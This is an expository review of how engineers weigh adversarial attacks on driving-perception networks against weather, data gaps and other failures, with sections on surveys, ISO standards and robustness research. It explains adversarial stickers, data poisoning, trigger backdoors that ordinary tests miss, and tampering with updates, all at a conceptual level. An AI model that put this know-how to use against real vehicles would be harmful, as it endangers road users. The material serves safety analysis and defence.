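# How practitioners weigh adversarial attacks against other safety properties of automotive perception networks

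## The perception network, its safety properties and the attacks in question

Cars that brake, steer or drive by themselves rely on perception networks. These are neural networks that identify objects, lanes, signs or free space in data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Engineers train them on large sets of labelled examples instead of writing rules by hand, and the networks apply the patterns they learn to unlabelled scenes. Rain, low sun, dirt on a lens or an object missing from the training data can cause errors. In an adversarial attack, a person causes errors deliberately, for instance with a printed sticker on a traffic sign.

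Whoever builds or approves such a car has to divide a limited supply of engineers, test drives, labelled data and on-board computing power among all these sources of error. The share that should go to deliberate attacks depends on what an attack does to the car, how likely it is, how many cars it reaches and how much the defence impairs ordinary driving. Judging this requires knowing where the network sits in the car and what else can go wrong with it.

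### From a camera frame to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps onto the road 40 metres ahead. Its camera records 30 frames a second, so the car moves just under half a metre between frames.

The perception network receives a frame as a grid of pixel values and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score. Software then discards the boxes with low scores and merges duplicates. Other networks label every pixel with a class such as road, kerb or vehicle, which shows the free space ahead of the car.

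A single frame's list is too noisy to act on. A tracker compares it with the lists from earlier frames, links the boxes that plausibly belong to one object, and estimates the object's speed and direction. Trackers typically wait for several matching detections before they confirm an object, and they keep a confirmed object on the list for a while if the detector misses it. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), who work at the large automotive supplier Bosch, point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that tracking is hard when the detector finds an object only now and then.

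Sensor fusion combines information from the camera with information from radar or lidar. Engineers can merge the raw data, the features inside the networks or the final estimates (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020, *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*; DNN means deep neural network and HAD means highly automated driving). If the radar returns an echo from where the camera network detects a pedestrian, the system has evidence from two separate sensors that it should brake.

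The planner predicts the paths of the car and the pedestrian, computes that they will meet in about 2.9 seconds, and requests braking. Control software turns the request into brake pressure. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. Ignoring software and brake delays, the system therefore has almost two seconds, or more than fifty frames, to find the pedestrian.

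Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, treat this modular pipeline of sensing, perception, planning and control as standard. Some developers instead train a single network to turn sensor data into driving commands, and Abrecht and colleagues note that such end-to-end systems raise additional challenges.

The consequences of a perception error also depend on who is driving. SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into six levels. In the SAE Update (2022) chart, Levels 0 to 2 are driver support, which means the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help, including automatic emergency braking, even though it brakes without being asked. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed,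 and a Level 2 feature does both at once. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the complete driving task, as defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). According to the copy of the chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the person must drive when a Level 3 feature requests it, but a Level 4 feature does not require the person to take over. Level 4 features still work only within set limits, which do not apply at Level 5.

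The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving function is meant to work. Nominal performance is how well the network does its job in the ordinary conditions of that domain, when it is not under attack.

An attentive Level 2 driver can brake for a pedestrian the network has missed. At Level 3, the driver waits for the system to request a takeover, and a missed pedestrian does not trigger that request.

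### Adversarial examples

Write *f* for the network and *x* for its input, say a camera image that the network handles correctly. An adversarial example is an altered image *x* + δ for which

*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ measures its size, and ε is the largest size allowed. A common measure is the largest change to any one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the attacker can make each pixel at most 8 steps lighter or darker, which a person would hardly notice. The definition needs this bound because without it the attacker could replace a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a tree, and the new output would be correct.

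An attacker who has a copy of the network can compute how its error responds to each pixel, adjust every pixel's value slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. An attacker without a copy can develop the attack on a substitute network, but it may not work on the original. A detector outputs a list of objects, so an attack can remove a pedestrian's box, add a box over empty road, or change a box's class or position.

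A sticker does not quite fit the formula because it changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the sensible bound is on its area. It also has to work from many distances and angles and in different light, because the attacker does not choose where the car will be when the camera captures it. Sämann and colleagues require only that the pattern be "hardly visible or non-suspicious to humans", which covers both faint noise and stickers.

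### Three places to interfere

A network's behaviour depends on its input and its weights, the millions of numbers set during training. An attacker can interfere with the input, the training data, or the trained weights.

A physical attack changes the network's input by altering the scene, for example with a sticker, a projection or a light. It leaves the network itself unchanged and needs no access to the car's computers. Sämann and colleagues mention patterns placed on objects or directly on the camera lens. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) consider such patches of special interest in driving because an attacker can change the vehicle's surroundings instead of hacking into the vehicle. They argue that physical patches scale considerably better than attacks that add noise to the sensor data inside a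 car. However, they are comparing patches with a very demanding kind of attack, since someone who can already rewrite a car's sensor data probably has more access to the car than the attack requires.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data long before the car is on the road, by adding manipulated images or false labels. Ordinary training then builds the fault into the network's weights. Pavlitska and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads manipulated images to a dataset so that the network behaves incorrectly in specific contexts. If the network behaves incorrectly only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular mark on a sign, it has a backdoor. Ordinary tests are unlikely to expose a backdoor because their images do not contain the trigger.

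Tampering with the delivered model means altering its weights after training. The attacker might do this at a supplier, in the car's memory, or in an over-the-air update, which a manufacturer uses to send software or network weights to vehicles remotely. Apart from its unusual payload, this is a conventional software attack, so protections such as digital signatures and access control apply. Pavlitska and colleagues name the model update and training pipeline as an asset that needs protection but do not analyse it further, on the grounds that the limitations of neural networks do not affect it directly.

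The formula for adversarial examples describes only changes to the input, with the network's weights held fixed. An attacker who poisons the training data or rewrites the weights is not limited by the perturbation bound ε, and may leave every input image unaltered until the trigger appears.

### What else competes for the effort

The fullest list of safety concerns that engineers weigh against adversarial attacks comes from Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch. They define a safety concern as a source of a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness of a fault-free system that can lead to hazardous behaviour once something triggers it. They identify fourteen concerns in four categories.

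| Category | Safety concern | An instance |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Highly limited specifiability of the operational design domain | Nobody can describe an intersection down to every texture and shade |
| | Insufficient coverage of the open world | A finite dataset misses rare objects and events |
| | Distributional shift over time | Sensors age, seasons change and electric scooters appear |
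| Data and data set preparation | Leakage in the development cycle | Almost identical frames land in both training and test sets, so test scores come out too high |
| | Insufficient labelling quality | Wrong labels cause errors and also distort the evaluation |
| | Susceptibility to data biases | Wheelchair users are rarer in the data than walking pedestrians |
| | Domain mismatch | The training images come from a different camera or region |
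| Network characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | A standard training objective treats a person mistaken for road like a bus mistaken for a truck |
| | Uncertainty quantification challenges | Confidence scores are unreliable, and more so on unfamiliar data |
| | Brittleness | A small change to the image causes a large change in the output |
| | Incomprehensibility | Engineers cannot trace how the network reached a result |
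| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Two networks with equal scores have quite different weaknesses |
| | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | An average score gives a distant object the same weight as a near one |
| | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Test data contain too few rare cases to measure performance on them |

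Deliberate attacks with adversarial examples come under brittleness, one of fourteen concerns. A network is brittle if its output changes greatly when its input changes in ways that do not alter the meaning of the scene. Brittleness also covers changes in illumination, weather and sensor noise, and detections that flicker from one video frame to the next.

Abrecht and colleagues do not rank the concerns, and they say that some overlap, so the list does not imply that adversarial attacks carry a fourteenth of the weight or less. One countermeasure can also address several concerns. Sensor fusion, for example, may help against adversarial examples and flickering detections, and with estimating uncertainty. Other countermeasures address one concern but worsen another, as when training on attacked images lowers nominal performance.

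The 2020 version of the list, by Willers and colleagues, also at Bosch, had nine concerns, including brittleness, which covered adversarial patches. After four years of discussion with safety experts, the revision left that entry unchanged. It split one old concern, that the data may not represent the real world, into four, and added two new ones, about model building and about the gap between what developers intend and what they get. This is one company's experience, and the brittleness entry may have stayed the same because it was right the first time.

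Sämann and colleagues, at the supplier Valeo and at Volkswagen, divide the same topic into five limitations. These are properties the network lacks, whereas the Bosch list sorts weaknesses by where they come from.

- Lack of generalization: accuracy falls when the input differs from the training data, for example when a network trained on European-looking cities runs in Asia.
- Lack of robustness: disturbances in the input degrade performance. Dust, raindrops, smashed insects on the lens and lost data packets belong here, and so do adversarial attacks, which Sämann and colleagues call a serious perturbation.
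- Lack of explainability: nobody can say rigorously which features of the image led to the result.
- Lack of plausibility: the network reports things that physics rules out, such as a pedestrian of impossible size, sometimes with high confidence.
- Lack of efficiency: the network needs too much time, memory or computation for the hardware in the car.

Efficiency matters to safety because a late detection, even a correct one, can do the same harm as a missed one. Sämann and colleagues add that limited hardware restricts the choice of network and the use of redundancy. A second network that cross-checks the first may catch an attack, but it uses computing capacity that could otherwise run a larger detector for night and rain.

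*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of practical safety methods, divides the subject similarly. Its contributors include people at BMW, Audi, Volkswagen, Opel, Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF. One of its nine chapters on methods deals with adversarial attacks. The others cover datasets, robust training, interpretability, uncertainty, combining several predictions, verification, network architecture and compression.

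### From a triggering condition to a hazard

A weakness in the network causes harm only if something triggers it and the resulting error passes through the rest of the car. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), models this process for driving functions, and Abrecht and colleagues apply the model to a missed stop sign.

A car approaches an intersection with a stop sign, and someone has placed an adversarial patch in the scene. The patch is the triggering condition, the circumstance in a scene that activates a functional insufficiency. Here the insufficiency is the network's sensitivity to such patterns, which comes from brittleness. Once activated, it causes the network to systematically miss the sign. This is an output insufficiency, a wrong result from one element of the system. The car may then fail to stop, which is the hazardous behaviour.

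The network may also fail to recognise a sign that has no patch but is of a type missing from the training data, and the car may again drive on. The wrong output is the same, but the trigger is a legitimate sign and the source is a gap in the training data. More pictures of such signs would close that gap but would do little against the patch. Abrecht and colleagues give this as a reason to start from the sources of error, because one wrong output can have different triggers that call for different remedies.

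Not every error in the network leads to a failure of the driving system. If the network mistakes the unfamiliar sign for another sign that also requires a stop, the car still stops. Sämann and colleagues define an error as a measurable malfunction of the network and a failure as a malfunction of the whole driving system, such as needless braking.

### Safety, security and the four standards

Safety engineering deals with unintended harm, while security engineering deals with people who want the system to fail. The car industry has separate standards for each, and four documents are relevant here.

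- ISO 26262 covers functional safety: hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether the cause is a random hardware failure or a systematic fault.
- ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF: hazards from functional insufficiencies in a system that has no fault.
- ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity risk management for a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from concept to decommissioning.
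- ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the parts of a vehicle that use artificial intelligence.

Tampering with the delivered model clearly falls under ISO/SAE 21434, but the sticker on the stop sign is harder to classify. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), includes an overview table that assigns causes of hazards to standards. The table assigns attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434. It assigns the influence of the vehicle's surroundings, including weather and passive infrastructure, to ISO 21448 itself and ISO 26262, among others. A stop sign with a sticker seems to fit both descriptions, because someone put the sticker there to cause an error, but it is a roadside object and doesn't touch any computer in the car.

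The stated scope of ISO 21448 is stricter, excluding cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. On that reading, the adversarial patch that Abrecht and colleagues use to explain the ISO 21448 chain falls outside the standard and does not belong in a SOTIF analysis. The newest document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), does not settle whether attacks belong in a safety analysis, because its scope lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors but does not mention attacks. ISO has marked both documents for revision.

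The Bosch example still makes good engineering sense. The team responsible for SOTIF has to deal with brittleness anyway, because rain and glare can also cause wrong outputs, and the path from a wrong output to a car that does not stop is the same whatever the trigger. The standards differ in how engineers assess that trigger. They consider how often rain occurs in the operational design domain, whereas for a sticker they consider how hard it would be to make one that works and how many people would want to. Pavlitska and colleagues assessed the same camera network both ways, using the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, and the lack of robustness appears in both.

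## What practitioners say about adversarial attacks

Researchers who interviewed engineers of driving systems asked mostly about requirements, data and testing, while those who asked about attacks in detail mostly heard from people in other industries, such as healthcare and IT security. Most of the answers also date from 2022 or earlier, and opinions may have changed since.

### Engineers who build and test driving systems

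For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) held seven group interviews with 19 people at five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. They found the participants mainly through the Swedish car industry. The group included product owners, machine learning engineers, data scientists and a system safety engineer, so they worked close to the perception networks.

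Seventeen of the 19 participants discussed how to break a requirement for the whole car into requirements for its parts, 12 discussed the operational design domain, and 11 discussed scenarios and edge cases. One participant collects more images of night or snow if the network performs badly in those conditions. Another asked how anyone could know that a dataset includes a wide enough variety of children. A third suspected that annotators label people less accurately in pictures of rainy nights.

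Habibullah and colleagues report five topics under requirements, and attacks are not among them. On quality, the participants named performance, reliability, robustness, safety and comfort, and security came up as something engineers trade against safety. The absence of attacks is weak evidence that practitioners are indifferent to them. The interviewers asked about documentation, safety and quality but, as far as their description goes, not about attackers, and a single remark can easily be lost when researchers sort more than ten hours of talk into themes. Still, participants who were free to talk about the safety of perception networks talked about snow, children and labels, which is probably a fair sign of what occupies them at work.

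*Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) uses the same interviews to study data, annotation and relations between companies, so it does not add a second sample. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) draws on sixteen separate interviews, conducted between March and June 2025 at thirteen organisations in the Swedish car industry. The organisations include one car maker, several large suppliers, and smaller firms that provide annotation, perception software or data. The paper studies how requirements evolve during development, so it provides recent evidence about the people who build these systems but no basis for ranking attacks against other problems.

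*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, by Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), has more information on attacks than any other automotive survey. They sent a 107-question questionnaire to their own contacts and to addresses collected from GitHub, and kept 100 complete replies from people who test driving systems. Of these respondents, 54 had carried out adversarial testing, and 47 of those 54 used a defence such as training on attacked images. Because 59 of the 100 respondents work at research institutes, the results don't show that half the industry tests for attacks.

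Liao and colleagues then asked open questions about the shortcomings of current testing. They mention 27 follow-up participants, but their percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers only if there were 73 responses. Assuming 73 responses, the four demands about testing single vehicles divide as follows.

| What respondents find lacking | All responses | From industry | From research |
|---|---|---|---|
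| Variety of corner cases | 43 | 23 | 20 |
| Simulation that matches the road | 37 | 16 | 21 |
| Comprehensive test criteria | 22 | 8 | 14 |
| Effective defences against attacks | 19 | 3 | 16 |

A corner case is a rare or extreme scene. One respondent's example was a car travelling fast through heavy fog at night when a black animal crosses the road. Industry respondents mention corner cases almost eight times as often as attacks, while researchers mention the two about equally often. The row on attacks covers jammed sensors and attacks on communication between vehicles as well as adversarial examples. Fourteen of its 19 responses name adversarial attacks.

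Liao and colleagues conclude that industry worries less about attacks. That is the natural reading, but three responses are very few. The question was also about what testing lacks, so an engineer satisfied with the company's attack tests had no reason to mention them. One respondent thought that security would not get enough attention, "maybe only until the accident happens".

### Attacks met and feared in other industries

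The earliest of these studies is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft. They interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Ten of the organisations were in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government, and none made cars. Only five claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, whose main worries were targeted phishing emails and malware, called attacks on machine learning "futuristic".

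The interviewers also asked each organisation to pick the attack that would hurt it most. Ten picked poisoning, six picked model stealing (copying a network by sending it many queries), and two picked adversarial examples. None picked physical adversarial examples or attacks on the machine learning supply chain, which matter most for cars. Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical examples ranked low because the organisations had no cars or drones. Hospitals and banks have little reason to fear a sticker on a road sign, so the lack of votes doesn't indicate how a car maker would rank physical attacks.

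In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) reached more people with an anonymous questionnaire. Healthcare and IT security were the largest sectors among their 139 respondents, and about eight people worked in computer vision. *Why do so?*, also by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), presents the same replies in shorter form, so the two papers count as one survey.

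Twenty-four of the 139 respondents said that somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only five described attacks on machine learning. Two of those were poisoning and three were evasion, which is the security field's name for attacks with adversarial examples. Of the other 19 descriptions, nine were blank or too vague to classify, six concerned data breaches, and four were conventional security incidents such as stolen computing power.

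Two of the three evasion reports concerned autonomous vehicles. In both, image recognition errors had led to dangerous path planning, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The only automotive attacks in the survey may therefore be ordinary perception failures. Some incidents recorded as ordinary failures could also be attacks, because an engineer who sees only a missed sign in a log cannot tell whether an adversarial patch or an unfamiliar sign design caused it. Two reports are too few to estimate how often either mistake happens.

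About 17% of the respondents thought an attack on their AI systems within twelve months was likely or very likely, and about half thought it was unlikely or very unlikely. Before describing any particular attack, Grosse and colleagues also asked about the most pressing security challenges. They sorted the answers by topic, and one answer could count under several. Data problems such as leaks came up 52 times, conventional security 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times. Respondents named poisoning seven times and evasion three times.

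These figures compare adversarial attacks with data leaks and weak passwords. The question was about security, so the respondents had little reason to bring up bad weather or missing training data. Kumar and colleagues deliberately left out failures without an attacker. Neither study therefore shows whether practitioners rank attacks above or below ordinary perception errors, which is the comparison an automotive team has to make.

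The ratings are noisy. Grosse and colleagues included an invented threat, a pattern in the training data that deletes the network after training. Respondents rated it clearly lower than the real attacks, but some still expressed high concern about it. As many as 35 of the 139 respondents may also have been academics without industry experience.

### Reasons for concern and for dismissal

The reasons behind the ratings are more useful to an automotive engineer than the ratings themselves, because the engineer can check whether each reason would hold for a car. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents why evasion was or was not relevant to their work. The most frequent reasons follow, with the number of times the researchers counted each.

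| Evasion is relevant because | Count | Evasion is irrelevant because | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lowers the model's performance | 11 | Attackers cannot reach the input data | 11 |
| It matters, though not as a security issue | 6 | It does not apply to this use | 10 |
| It leads to wrong decisions | 4 | Nobody would have the motive or ability | 7 |
| It is easy to carry out | 4 | A defence is in place | 4 |
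| It is hard to defend against | 4 | It is hard to carry out | 3 |

The most common reason for dismissing evasion attacks, that attackers cannot reach the inputs, does not hold for cars. A hospital can restrict access to its scans, but anyone can stand beside a road and put something in front of a camera. The doubt about motive applies to cars much better, since it is hard to see what most people would gain from making a stranger's car miss a stop sign. Answers that depend on the application have to be reconsidered for cars, because a sticker that hides a pedestrian matters more if the car brakes by itself than if it only sounds a warning.

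Six respondents called evasion relevant but not a security issue. One of them thought it might be overfitting, where a network learns peculiarities of its training data instead of the general pattern. That person would presumably give the problem to the people who train the network, not to the security team.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, looked more closely at how people arrive at such judgements. They interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, none of them in the car industry. Each participant drew the steps of a machine learning project and discussed where it might be attacked. The interviewers then presented some known attacks and asked how they would work in the participant's project.

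Five of the 15 participants did not mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers asked. Seven doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability, and four put the responsibility on somebody else. They did not doubt conventional security threats in this way. Participants also mixed the two subjects. One, who worked in healthcare, began by considering how someone might fool the network and ended up talking about the access keys to the company's systems. Several companies had people checking data or retrained their networks regularly. These measures make some attacks harder, but the companies had mostly introduced them for other reasons.

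The questionnaire that accompanied the interviews comes closest to comparing performance with security. Of the 14 respondents, 13 said performance was on their company's checklist for machine learning, and six said security was. But a checklist does not show how much effort each item gets, and "security" here covers far more than adversarial examples.

In the larger survey by Grosse and colleagues, respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning rated those attacks as more relevant, and their organisations had more protective measures. Learning how the attacks work may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to read about them, and the survey data cannot show which. The gap between researchers and industry in the automotive survey by Liao and colleagues is also hard to interpret. Researchers may see a danger that busy test engineers overlook, or they may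 overrate a problem that they study for a living.

The silence of car makers also calls for careful interpretation because those that have thought hardest about attacks may be the least willing to discuss them with outsiders. Bieringer and colleagues approached two large multinational companies, and both refused to take part after assessing the risk to themselves. Car makers and their main suppliers are also large multinationals.

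### Four positions

These studies and the industry papers are consistent with four positions on how much attention adversarial attacks deserve. An engineer could hold two of these positions at once.

Industry respondents in the study by Liao and colleagues seem to put ordinary performance ahead of adversarial attacks. They gave 23 responses about corner cases and three about attacks, although this is a count of complaints, not a ranking. A participant in the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues said more explicitly that evasion was "not as high on my priority list", but this person worked on human resources software.

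The best argument for this position is that ordinary hazards are much more common than attacks. Every car encounters dusk, spray and badly loaded trailers, so a network that handles them better makes a great many journeys safer. A defence against stickers helps only where somebody has put one up, and it may make the network perform somewhat worse on ordinary hazards. The argument would weaken if crash investigators began to find deliberate attacks behind a noticeable share of perception failures, and it would fail if people started using a cheap method of fooling cars.

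**Adversarial tests are worth running to check for brittleness, even if no one ever attacks the network.** Abrecht and colleagues are close to this view, since they treat adversarial examples as one form of brittleness. Among researchers, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) also connects adversarial examples to SOTIF.

The case for the probe can be put in a formula. Let *L* measure how wrong the network's output is, and let *y* be the correct answer for the image *x*. A test with random disturbances estimates the average error,

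E[*L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*)],

where δ is a disturbance drawn at random, such as sensor noise. An adversarial test looks for the largest error within the permitted size of change,

max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

An image has so many pixels that random disturbances will almost never produce the worst combination of pixel changes. A directed search can come much closer to it with far fewer trials, and so reveals weaknesses that an average over random disturbances hides. But rain and glare may never trigger a weakness that only a directed search can find. Engineers could test this by ranking a set of networks by their results under attack and again by their results in fog, glare and unfamiliar scenes. If the two rankings were unrelated, the adversarial test would be a poor measure of how easily networks fail without an attack.

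**One view is that attacks are a problem for vehicle security, not for the perception network.** The person who gave evasion a low priority also described machine learning security as a "concern of the other teams". Some of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed expected their cloud provider to supply robust algorithms. These people work outside the car industry, so their comments show that the attitude exists but not that automotive engineers share it. ISO 21448 makes a similar separation by excluding cybersecurity threats from its scope.

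One argument for this division of labour is that attackers usually take the easiest route. Security engineers look at the whole vehicle and can compare the risk from a sticker with the risk from a stolen update key, whereas a team that hardens only the network may leave easier attacks open. The division would be harder to defend if a roadside object made a production car do something dangerous while all its security controls were working. The security team would then have nothing to repair, and the perception team would have to fix the problem.

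**Fleet scale makes attacks a priority even if they are rare.** A manufacturer installs the same network in every car of a model, so someone who plants a backdoor in the training data or in an update could make many cars fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. None of the practitioners quoted above makes this argument. Willers and colleagues come closest with their claim about how well physical patches scale, but that claim only compares one kind of attack with another.

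However, the ability of one attack to affect a whole fleet does not by itself make attacks a higher priority than ordinary failures. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 cars, and each year there is a one in 10,000 chance of an attack that causes a dangerous failure in every car. The expected number of failures is ten a year. It is also ten if an ordinary weakness gives each car a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure each year. Both numbers grow in proportion to the fleet, so its size does not affect the comparison.

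The ordinary failures happen a few at a time, so the manufacturer can learn from the early ones, whereas the attack causes 100,000 at once or none. The position therefore depends on simultaneous failures being worse than the same number spread over many years. That is plausible, since ambulances and hospitals could not cope with thousands of crashes on one day. The position would be much weaker if manufacturers could show that they reliably catch a compromised update after it has reached a few hundred cars, or if an attack that works on one car usually failed on others with the same network because their cameras and software versions differ.

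## Whether adversarial failure differs from ordinary perception failure

Adversarial examples are a sensible test of a perception network's ordinary safety only if attacks and bad weather expose the same weaknesses. If they do, work on one problem should help with the other. There is good evidence that attacks and random noise expose a shared weakness, but the evidence for fog is poor. An attacker can also trigger weaknesses that ordinary driving would almost never expose.

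### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that we should expect any network that makes some mistakes on noisy images to have adversarial examples. They use Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel value, like the grain in a night photograph. The standard deviation, σ, is the typical size of these changes.

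In this argument, an image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so its space has *n* = 150,528 dimensions. The error set is the region of this space containing the images that the network gets wrong. Suppose the region's boundary is flat, as it would be for a linear model, and a correctly handled image lies at distance *d* from that boundary.

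Noise moves the image in a random direction, but only the part of the movement that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. The network makes an error when this number exceeds *d*, so its error rate in noise is

μ = Φ(−*d*/σ),

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. Solving for the distance gives

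*d* = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If the network gets 1% of the noisy images wrong, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, and the nearest error lies 2.33σ from the original image.

Each of the *n* random changes adds about σ² to the squared length of the noise, so a typical noisy image is about σ√*n*, or 388σ, from the original. The nearest error is about 167 times closer, even though the network handles 99% of the noisy images correctly.

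If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, the noise typically changes each value by about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, which anyone would notice. Reaching the nearest error takes a total change of only 0.23, which averages less than one step per value.

The gap comes from the number of dimensions. Ford and colleagues point out that in an input with only three values, typical noise of this strength has length 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. In a 32 × 32 colour image, the noise has length 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. A full high-definition camera frame has more than six million values, and by the same calculation the noise is about a thousand times as long as that distance.

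The formula also shows that making a network more reliable in noise does little to stop an attacker. Cutting the error rate in noise by a factor of ten thousand, from 1% to one in a million, only increases *d* from 2.33σ to 4.75σ, so the attacker needs a change about twice as large.

### How well real networks fit the flat boundary

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so Ford and colleagues measured how far real networks depart from the formula for a flat boundary. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the nearest error with a standard step-by-step attack on the pixels. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 images in ten classes) and ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs), and most of the distances they found were close to the formula's prediction.

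In one example, a network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, it found an image at 0.024 that the network labeled "indri", a kind of lemur. An estimate based on one kind of mistake can therefore miss a much closer one. Even closer errors may exist, because the attack does not prove that it has found the nearest one.

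Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for an error set of any shape. If the error rate in noise is μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Training cannot increase this bound without reducing the error rate in noise. However, the theorem only covers distances from noisy images. A clean image could be farther from any error, and the evidence that it usually is not comes from the measurements.

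Some networks depart from the formula. Adversarial training (training on attacked images) moved the errors farther from the clean images than a flat boundary would allow. On the easy task of recognizing handwritten digits, one such network became more robust to small adversarial changes but no better at handling noise.

Evidence from failed defences also supports the view that adversarial and ordinary perception failures reflect a shared weakness. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. These defences made errors harder for standard attacks to find but did not remove them. None improved the network's accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have given early warning that they did not work.

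The other result involves no attacker. A network trained with noise classified 57% of heavily noisy ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 10% after ordinary JPEG compression. It labelled one picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence afterwards, though a person can hardly tell the two versions apart. If a car maker tested a network on uncompressed images and then installed it behind a camera that compresses them, the network could fail in a similar way.

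### Predictive but fragile features

A flat boundary explains why errors lie close to an image, but not why the boundary lies where it does. One explanation is that training rewards separating the classes in the training data, so a network learns whatever details help, including ones that people ignore or cannot see.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures with most of the information removed. When they kept only very fine patterns, so faint that they had to rescale the images to show them to readers, the network still classified more than half of the pictures correctly. Accuracy was above 30% when they kept only the coarsest patterns, which left coloured blobs. Chance would be far below 1%, since the standard ImageNet task has a thousand classes.

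Yin and colleagues connect the faint patterns to experiments that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019 as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. According to Yin and colleagues, those experiments show that some imperceptibly altered images contain features that help a network classify new images. These features help predict the correct label on ordinary test images, but a change too small to see can destroy or imitate them.

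Suppose that the reflective coating on real stop signs gives camera images a fine texture. A network could learn to recognize stop signs by that texture. If mud hid the texture, the network might miss the sign. An attacker could cause the same error by printing a pattern that disrupts the texture, or cause a false detection by putting a similar texture on an advertisement. All of these failures would come from relying on the texture, and a network that relied on the octagon and the lettering instead would be less prone to them.

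Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) survey the fragile-features account and several rival explanations in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, and conclude that none is generally accepted. The fragile-features account does fit the otherwise puzzling fact that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar images can learn similar fragile features.

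This account also explains why a good test score is weak evidence that a network is robust. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so both contain the fragile features, and a network that relies on those features scores higher.

### Robustness to attacks and to fog can diverge

Resistance to attacks does not generally bring resistance to weather, or the reverse, which suggests that the two kinds of failure do not depend on exactly the same weakness. The evidence comes from Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. They trained the same kind of network in four ways and tested each version on clean images and on images with added disturbances. The percentages below are the shares of correct answers, averaged over five strengths of disturbance for the disturbed images.

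| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 88 |
| Snow | 85 | 88 | 83 | 89 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Low contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |

AutoAugment is a learned mixture of ordinary image transformations. Shot noise resembles the grain a sensor produces in poor light.

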